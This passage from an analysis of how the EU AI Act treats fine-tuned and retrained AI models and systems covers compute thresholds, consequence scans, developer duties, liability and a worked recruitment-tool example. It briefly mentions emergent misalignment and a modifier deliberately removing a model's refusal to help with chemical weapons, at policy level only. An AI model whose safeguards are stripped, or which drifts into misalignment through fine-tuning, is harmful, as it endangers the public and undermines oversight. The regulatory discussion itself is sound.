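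The other is to compare answers question by question, using Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA). This measure subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides the result by its largest possible value. A score of 1 means complete agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Suppose both versions of a model answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. By chance, they would agree on about 65% of them. If they actually agree on 90%, the score is (0.90 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65), or about 0.71. If they agree on only 70%, the score is about 0.13, even though both versions are equally accurate.

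Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability profiles because general-purpose models are defined by the wide range of tasks they can perform, and comparing individual answers across that range would take an impractical number of benchmarks. But they acknowledge that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risks, can change while its capabilities stay the same. Emergent misalignment is a change of this kind, so a capability profile could miss it. They suggest adding a profile of the model's tendencies but leave this to future work.

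They also decline to set a threshold for either measure. They consider the question of how much change makes a new model a policy decision that would require data on how many modified models each possible threshold would cover. Compute could still serve as an easier substitute for testing if experiments showed that it predicts the change in behaviour, and they outline how to check this.

Pacchiardi and colleagues' doubts about prediction are more awkward for the Commission. They considered whether a provider could predict the most that a given amount of fine-tuning could change a model, much as the provider of a high-risk system can plan for pre-determined changes. They know of no technique that does this and doubt that one will appear soon. Yet the Commission argues that an original provider cannot foresee modifications above the one-third threshold, which suggests that it can foresee smaller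 ones. If Pacchiardi and colleagues are right, an original provider can test some likely kinds of fine-tuning but cannot guarantee the results of the rest.

### Adding a scan for consequences

Hacker and Holweg want to keep the compute threshold and also require anyone who modifies a model to carry out a "consequence scan", a structured review of who could be affected and what could go wrong. A modifier would become a provider if it exceeded the threshold or if the scan revealed a major risk. They were responding to the April draft, although they describe its threshold as a third of the original model's compute, which is the July test.

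In one of their examples, a company fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a real person of a crime. The training run may be tiny, but a scan would have detected the personal data and the risk of false accusations. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass. The test also covers changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a database of sensitive nuclear documents, though in such cases they would apply provider status only when the risks are potentially catastrophic.

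The scan takes much less work than the strictest option discussed, which treats every fine-tuning as substantial until comprehensive tests show otherwise, but it is also less reliable. A review of the training data can identify hate speech or personal information, but it could easily miss the loss of safeguards that training on harmless data can cause. The company that would have to take on the duties also judges whether a risk is "major".

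Hacker and Holweg admit that their full programme, which includes testing the original and modified models side by side, could be prohibitive for smaller firms. They suggest that small firms that mainly customise existing models should only have to scan for consequences, follow established codes of conduct and fill in documentation templates. They would also introduce duties between the two present extremes. A modifier who makes a substantial change would have to carry out a proportionate risk assessment, but would not take on all the duties of a new model's maker.

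### Duties for original developers

Williams and colleagues, writing in March 2025, ask whether the law should regulate modifiers directly at all. Modifiers are numerous. The model-sharing platform Hugging Face then hosted more than 900,000 models, many of them apparently modified versions of others. Compliance costs burden small firms most, and a modifier may know too little about the original model to recognise the risks. Regulators would also have to supervise far more companies.

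Original developers have more money than those who modify their models, and they know the models better. Williams and colleagues would require original developers to consider likely modifications in their risk assessments and to introduce safeguards where feasible. Developers of closed models could monitor fine-tuning and withdraw access from customers who misuse it. Many such controls are impractical once a developer has published the weights. If the law regulated only original developers, a developer could also set up a subsidiary to do the fine-tuning that it was not allowed to do itself.

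They therefore recommend starting with rules for original developers and voluntary guidance for everyone, then adding duties for some modifiers if harm continues. These duties would apply to people who modify an already regulated model and either knowingly change its safeguards significantly or have other reason to believe the risk has become unacceptable. Heavy compute use would be only one possible warning sign. These modifiers would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable.

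This would cover someone who deliberately removes a model's refusal to help with chemical weapons, however little compute that takes. It would work less well against accidental misalignment, because a developer who does not test the modified model may have no reason to suspect a problem.

### Liability for a fine-tuned model

The revised Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, affects whom someone injured by a fine-tuned model can sue. It expressly covers software, including AI, and member states must transpose it into national law by December 2026. It provides compensation for death, personal injury, damage to consumers' property and loss of their data, but not for discrimination or defamation. Under Article 8(2), anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it counts as its manufacturer. They are not liable if the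 defect lies in a part that the modification did not affect.

The Directive defines "substantial" by reference to the safety rules that apply to the product. Hacker and Holweg argue that for AI these are the rules of the AI Act, which is more specific than the EU's general law on consumer products. A company that becomes a new provider under the Act would then automatically be a new manufacturer under the Directive, provided it meets the other conditions of Article 8(2). They favour aligning the two laws in this way because companies would otherwise have to apply two concepts of substantial modification to the same change.

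For general-purpose models, the argument relies on an analogy, since the Act's definition covers only systems. The European Commission states that its guidelines do not apply to liability law, so a court would not have to adopt the one-third threshold. If it did, hardly any fine-tuner would count as a manufacturer. A person injured because of a small but harmful fine-tuning run might then have to sue the original developer, whose model did not have the defect, or prove under national law that the fine-tuner was at fault. Under a consequence scan, the fine-tuner could be liable as the manufacturer. Hacker and Holweg accept that a modifier could be a manufacturer without being a provider under the AI Act.

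## Retraining and fine-tuning high-risk systems: the debate of 2025 and 2026

Article 3(23) has no compute threshold, so an employer that fine-tunes a high-risk recruitment tool on its own records can substantially modify it, even though the employer will almost never use a third of the compute that went into the underlying model. An unplanned change is a substantial modification if it affects the system's compliance or alters its purpose. The Commission has not yet explained how companies should decide whether a change does either.

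### Missing guidelines and later deadlines

Article 96(1)(c) of the AI Act obliges the Commission to issue guidelines on substantial modification, but the 2024 text sets no deadline. According to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026), a notice on an official EU portal, the Commission planned to develop guidance on a broad range of practical issues during 2026. The Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) came out in May, more than three months late. They deal only with whether a system is high-risk, as Bollard, King and colleagues (2026) explain in *High Risk AI System Guidance Published*, and guidance on the obligations is to follow. In June, CERRE still described the guidelines on substantial modification as forthcoming, and no draft seems to have appeared by early December.

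The Digital Omnibus on AI also gives companies more time to comply than the 2024 Act did. The rules for the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as the law firm Arthur Cox explains. The rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, apply from 2 August 2028.

One reason for the delay was the lack of European standards. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026. By that update, they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. A provider that retrains a system therefore has no official guidance on what "affects" compliance means and, for most requirements, no official standard to test the result against.

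### Systems sold before the deadline

Under Article 111(2), the Act applies to high-risk systems supplied or first used before a cut-off date only if they later undergo "significant changes in their designs". Recital 177 treats such changes as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The original cut-off was 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed tying it to the date the high-risk rules start to apply, which would now be 2 December 2027 for a recruitment tool. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

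An employer with an older tool can therefore stay outside the high-risk rules as long as nobody changes the tool significantly. This gives employers a reason to keep an outdated model, even when retraining would make it more accurate or fairer.

The definition of substantial modification is also hard to apply to older systems. They never had a conformity assessment under the Act, so they have no plan in which the provider could have foreseen the change and no assessed purpose to compare with the new one. An authority would have to ask whether the change would have been substantial if the provider had assessed the original system.

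The word "designs" is also hard to apply. An employer that starts using an old applicant-ranking tool for promotions, without altering the software, changes the tool's purpose but arguably not its design. Recital 177 suggests that the Act should then apply, while the wording of the Article suggests that it should not. The Commission may settle the point in guidance on updates and modifications to existing systems, which a Portuguese government page, *Secondary Legislation / Implementing Acts*, lists among the Commission's plans.

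### One recruitment tool, seven changes

In his CERRE paper, Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg describes a retailer that buys a tool to rank applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Suppose, going beyond the paper, that the vendor declared two limits for retraining in the first conformity assessment. Accuracy must stay within 2 percentage points of the original 85%, and the selection-rate ratio (the share of women the tool shortlists divided by the share of men) must be at least 0.85.

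| Change | Substantial modification? | How settled |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new applications, within both limits | No | Clear |
| The same retraining, but the ratio falls to 0.79 | Yes, if the new version goes into use | Fairly clear |
| Retraining with no declared limits and a small shift between groups | Depends on the meaning of "affects" | Open |
| Fine-tuning on staff reviews to decide promotions | Yes, unless the vendor assessed this use | Clear |
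| Use for all the retailer's jobs | Depends on the purpose the vendor declared | Open |
| New scoring weights set by the retailer | No, within a range the vendor tested | Open outside that range |
| Replacement of the underlying general-purpose model | Probably, if unplanned and accuracy changes markedly | Partly open |

The vendor retrains the model every year on the latest twelve months of applications, then tests it on 10,000 women and 10,000 men. In the first year, accuracy is 86% and the tool shortlists 2,700 women and 3,000 men, a ratio of 0.90. The new version meets both limits, so it stays within the plan. In the second year, accuracy rises to 86.5%, but the tool shortlists 2,600 women and 3,300 men, and the ratio falls to 0.79.

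If the retrained system misses the limit, the vendor can no longer rely on the exception for planned changes and must ask whether the change affects compliance, though missing the limit does not by itself make the retraining a substantial modification. With a gap this large between women and men, the vendor could hardly claim that the requirements on bias were unaffected. It can keep the old version, retrain on corrected data, or carry out a new conformity assessment, which the new version might fail.

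A useful plan specifies the test as well as the limit, because the size of the test also affects whether the vendor can tell that the ratio has fallen below the limit. With 10,000 people in each group, sampling error leaves a 95% range of about 0.75 to 0.82 for the true ratio, clearly below the limit of 0.85. With 1,000 in each group, the same percentages would give a range of about 0.69 to 0.90, and the vendor could not be sure that the ratio had fallen below the limit.

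In Schnurr's version of the case, the retailer's own HR department does the retraining. The vendor's plan protects the retailer only if it covers retraining by customers, and the retailer must then be able to run the tests. If the retailer puts the 0.79 version into use, it probably becomes the provider.

Without declared limits, the answer depends on the disputed meaning of "affects". A slight shift in performance between groups is a substantial modification if any effect on compliance counts, but not if the change must put compliance in doubt.

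A vendor may want to try a new version on a random share of real applicants before releasing it. CERRE points out that this could count either as development work, which the Act exempts, or as use of a modified system. The exemption does not cover "testing in real-world conditions". Article 60 allows such tests for high-risk systems, but requires a testing plan, registration and the informed consent of the people involved. A vendor can avoid most of these difficulties by testing on stored applications instead.

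The retailer adds performance reviews and attendance records so that the tool can also rank staff for promotion. Annex III lists promotion decisions separately from recruitment, and nobody has tested the model on this kind of data. Schnurr's retailer also adds a feature that analyses video recordings. If that feature inferred staff emotions, a new assessment would not normally be enough, because the European Commission's online overview of the law, *AI Act*, lists emotion recognition in workplaces among the banned practices.

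If the retailer uses the unchanged tool to rank applicants for every job it advertises, from cashier to accountant, the purpose is still recruitment. Schnurr considers such an expansion within one listed use ambiguous and wants guidance on how large it must be. The vendor's documents could decide the matter, since the intended purpose includes the context and conditions stated there. If the vendor assessed the tool only for "entry-level retail roles", the retailer can extend it to fewer jobs without changing the intended purpose than if the vendor had assessed it for "retail jobs".

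The vendor's settings page lets customers choose how much each factor counts. Suppose the retailer raises the weight on unbroken employment from the vendor's 20% to 60%. Applicants who took parental leave now rank lower, although no code or training data has changed. The retailer can argue that the vendor foresaw such changes because it provided the setting. But the vendor may have expected customers to adjust the weight without assessing what happens at 60%. A vendor can avoid the dispute by testing a range, say 10% to 30%, and blocking values outside it.

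If the vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside the tool with a newer one and accuracy changes considerably, the exception for systems that continue to learn does not seem to apply, because the vendor has installed a different model. The vendor could still have planned the replacement, but it could not have tested a model that did not yet exist, and the Joint Research Centre study casts doubt on whether anyone can predict how far even fine-tuning will change a model. The plan would therefore have to specify tests that any replacement must pass before release. Without such a plan, the vendor has the duty to reassess, and the retailer remains a deployer.

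### Updates that add up

Limits set at the first assessment can also catch gradual change, depending on how the vendor writes them. Suppose the selection-rate ratio starts at 0.93 and each retraining lowers it by 0.02. The fourth retraining brings the ratio exactly to the limit of 0.85, and the fifth brings it to 0.83, which fails. If the vendor had instead promised that no version would be more than 0.03 below the one before, every version would pass, and after ten retrainings the ratio would be 0.73.

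However, fixed limits detect only changes in what the vendor measures. The tool could become steadily worse for applicants with foreign qualifications, or harder for recruiters to understand, without breaching either limit. Schnurr therefore suggests that the AI Office consider a "backstop", a periodic check of whether many small updates together amount to a substantial modification, but warns that this would add to the compliance burden. For the recruitment tool, it could mean repeating the full set of original tests once a year.

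A periodic check would not settle who is responsible when several companies have made the changes. For example, the vendor may have retrained the model four times and the retailer may have changed the weights twice. The last change may be trivial on its own, and the Act has no rule on whether the company that made it becomes responsible for the accumulated result. The companies may not know about each other's changes because, as CERRE notes, the Act does not appear to require a third party to tell the original provider that it has modified the system.

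The use of a system can also change gradually. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company gives all its employees a general-purpose AI assistant. HR staff first use it to summarise CVs, and some then ask it to compare candidates systematically. The company has never decided to introduce a recruitment system. Schnurr wants guidance on when such use makes the company a provider, and warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users of AI into providers of high-risk systems.

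### When one system's update upsets another

Schnurr's hospital case involves four AI systems from different vendors. The first estimates each patient's risk before surgery. The second uses that estimate when advising on anaesthetic doses, and the third uses it to set the threshold for postoperative alarms on the ward. The fourth helps allocate beds, based partly on the third system's output.

The first system's vendor recalibrates it on more recent patients, under a plan declared in advance, and the system's estimates for elderly patients improve. Suppose one patient's estimated risk falls from 12% to 8%, which moves them from the high-risk to the low-risk class. The ward system now sounds an alarm for this patient at a heart rate of 130 instead of 110, so no alarm sounds when their heart rate reaches 120. The ward system's vendor had tested the 130 threshold on patients whom the old version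 classed as low-risk, but the old version had classed this patient as high-risk.

The update to the first system is probably not a substantial modification, because the vendor planned it. Nobody has changed the ward system, and Article 3(23) requires a change to an AI system. An authority could treat the four systems as one, but then it would have to decide who provides the combined system, which no one has assessed as a whole. Schnurr leaves this question to the future guidance.

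Other parts of the Act offer some protection. Article 72 requires providers to monitor their systems after sale and, where relevant, to analyse how those systems interact with other AI systems. The ward system's vendor can hardly do this without knowing that the risk scores have changed. Only the hospital deals with all four vendors, so it could require notice of updates in its contracts and test the ward system on the new scores before accepting them.

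### How many updates should count

Schnurr would generally exclude routine updates from the regime, since developers change AI systems constantly and a strict rule could discourage improvements. The paper proposes sorting changes into four layers: the model, the surrounding system, the safeguards, and the organisation, which includes human oversight. For example, a retailer may affect compliance without changing the software if it stops having a recruiter check its hiring tool's rejections. The guidance would also include official lists of changes that do and do not qualify as substantial modifications.

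The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from several CERRE members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. CERRE attributes the views to the author alone and says that regulators, EU institutions and civil society groups also discussed the drafts. Still, companies that often update AI products would benefit from a lenient rule.

The cost argument for leniency is weakest for the vendors who retrain recruitment tools most often. They already have the documentation, assess their own systems and can probably reuse tests of anything an update did not affect, so an extra assessment should cost them relatively little. A retailer that becomes a provider has to prepare the documentation, assessment and tests from scratch, and a medical device maker may need to pay a notified body and wait for its decision.

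Lists of examples can also treat retrainings alike when their effects differ. The vendor retrained the system in the same way in both years, but only the second version disadvantaged women enough to breach the limit. A list that exempted "routine retraining on data of the same kind" would exempt both. The exemption would have to depend on test results, at least for changes to the model.

In November 2026, civil society groups urged EU leaders to back full enforcement of the Act, as *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* reports (Uuk, 2026). The appeal did not specifically address modified systems, but the people a recruitment tool rejects have an interest in the outcome of the debate over such systems, because they cannot see which version ranked them or whether anyone tested it.

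### Models for the guidance

The closest model is the Commission's guidance on the Cyber Resilience Act, which defines substantial modification in much the same way. The Commission adopted the final version on 27 July 2026. It is not binding and contains 67 practical examples, according to the Commission's *Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*. The law firm Lewis Silkin says it is more than 80 pages long.

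According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), the final guidance treats a software update as substantial if it changes the product's purpose, greatly changes its cybersecurity risks or affects whether it meets the essential requirements. The draft of March 2026 listed factors to consider, such as whether an update opens a new route for attackers or makes a known attack more likely. In *European Commission Publishes Final Cyber Resilience Act Implementation Guidance*, the Cybersecurity Coalition, which had raised concerns during the consultation, welcomes the final text partly because it reduces the risk that routine security fixes will trigger "disproportionate compliance burdens".

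Under this approach, a correction to the recruitment tool's login page would not count as a substantial modification, but a new connection to applicants' social media accounts could, because it gives attackers another way in. The approach works less well for retraining. A security engineer can often identify a new route for attackers by examining what an update adds, but nobody can tell from the new training data alone that the selection-rate ratio will fall to 0.79. Guidance for AI could use the same criterion, whether an update adds unforeseen risk, but applying it would require tests. Schnurr likewise values the cybersecurity guidance mainly for its method rather than its thresholds.

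The guidance is also more lenient on older products. According to Orrick, substantially modifying a product that predates the application of the Cyber Resilience Act does not oblige anyone to bring the entire product into compliance. The Commission would find it hard to do the same for AI, because under Article 111(2) the AI Act applies to an older system once its design changes significantly, without any such limit.

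Some vendors will have to comply with both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. The main duties of the Cyber Resilience Act start on 11 December 2027, nine days after the AI Act's rules for recruitment tools. A tool that the retailer installs on its own computers can fall under both laws, whereas software that runs only on the vendor's servers is usually outside the Cyber Resilience Act. Under that Act, manufacturers must keep their risk assessment up to date even when an update is not substantial. A similar practice for AI would record the small changes that a periodic review has to assess together.

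Medical device law offers a second model. MDCG 2020-3, guidance from a group of national device authorities, gives examples of significant and non-significant software changes and includes a flowchart. Schnurr recommends it as a source for the lists. It covers devices that hold certificates under the older directives and may stay on the market only if they do not change significantly. Article 111(2) raises the same problem for older AI systems, so the guidance may be even more useful there. A later document, MDCG 2025-6, covers how the device regulations and the AI Act fit together. The makers of the hospital's systems will need to check each update under both sets of rules.

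The planned European Product Act could change the framework on which the AI Act based its substantial modification rule. In June 2026, CERRE expected the Act that year and advised the AI Office to follow the revision closely so that the two sets of rules do not diverge. Even a proposal made in 2026 would be unlikely to become law before December 2027, since the Machinery Regulation took more than two years to pass. The first providers of high-risk recruitment tools will therefore probably have to apply Article 3(23) as it stands, with whatever guidance the Commission has issued by then.
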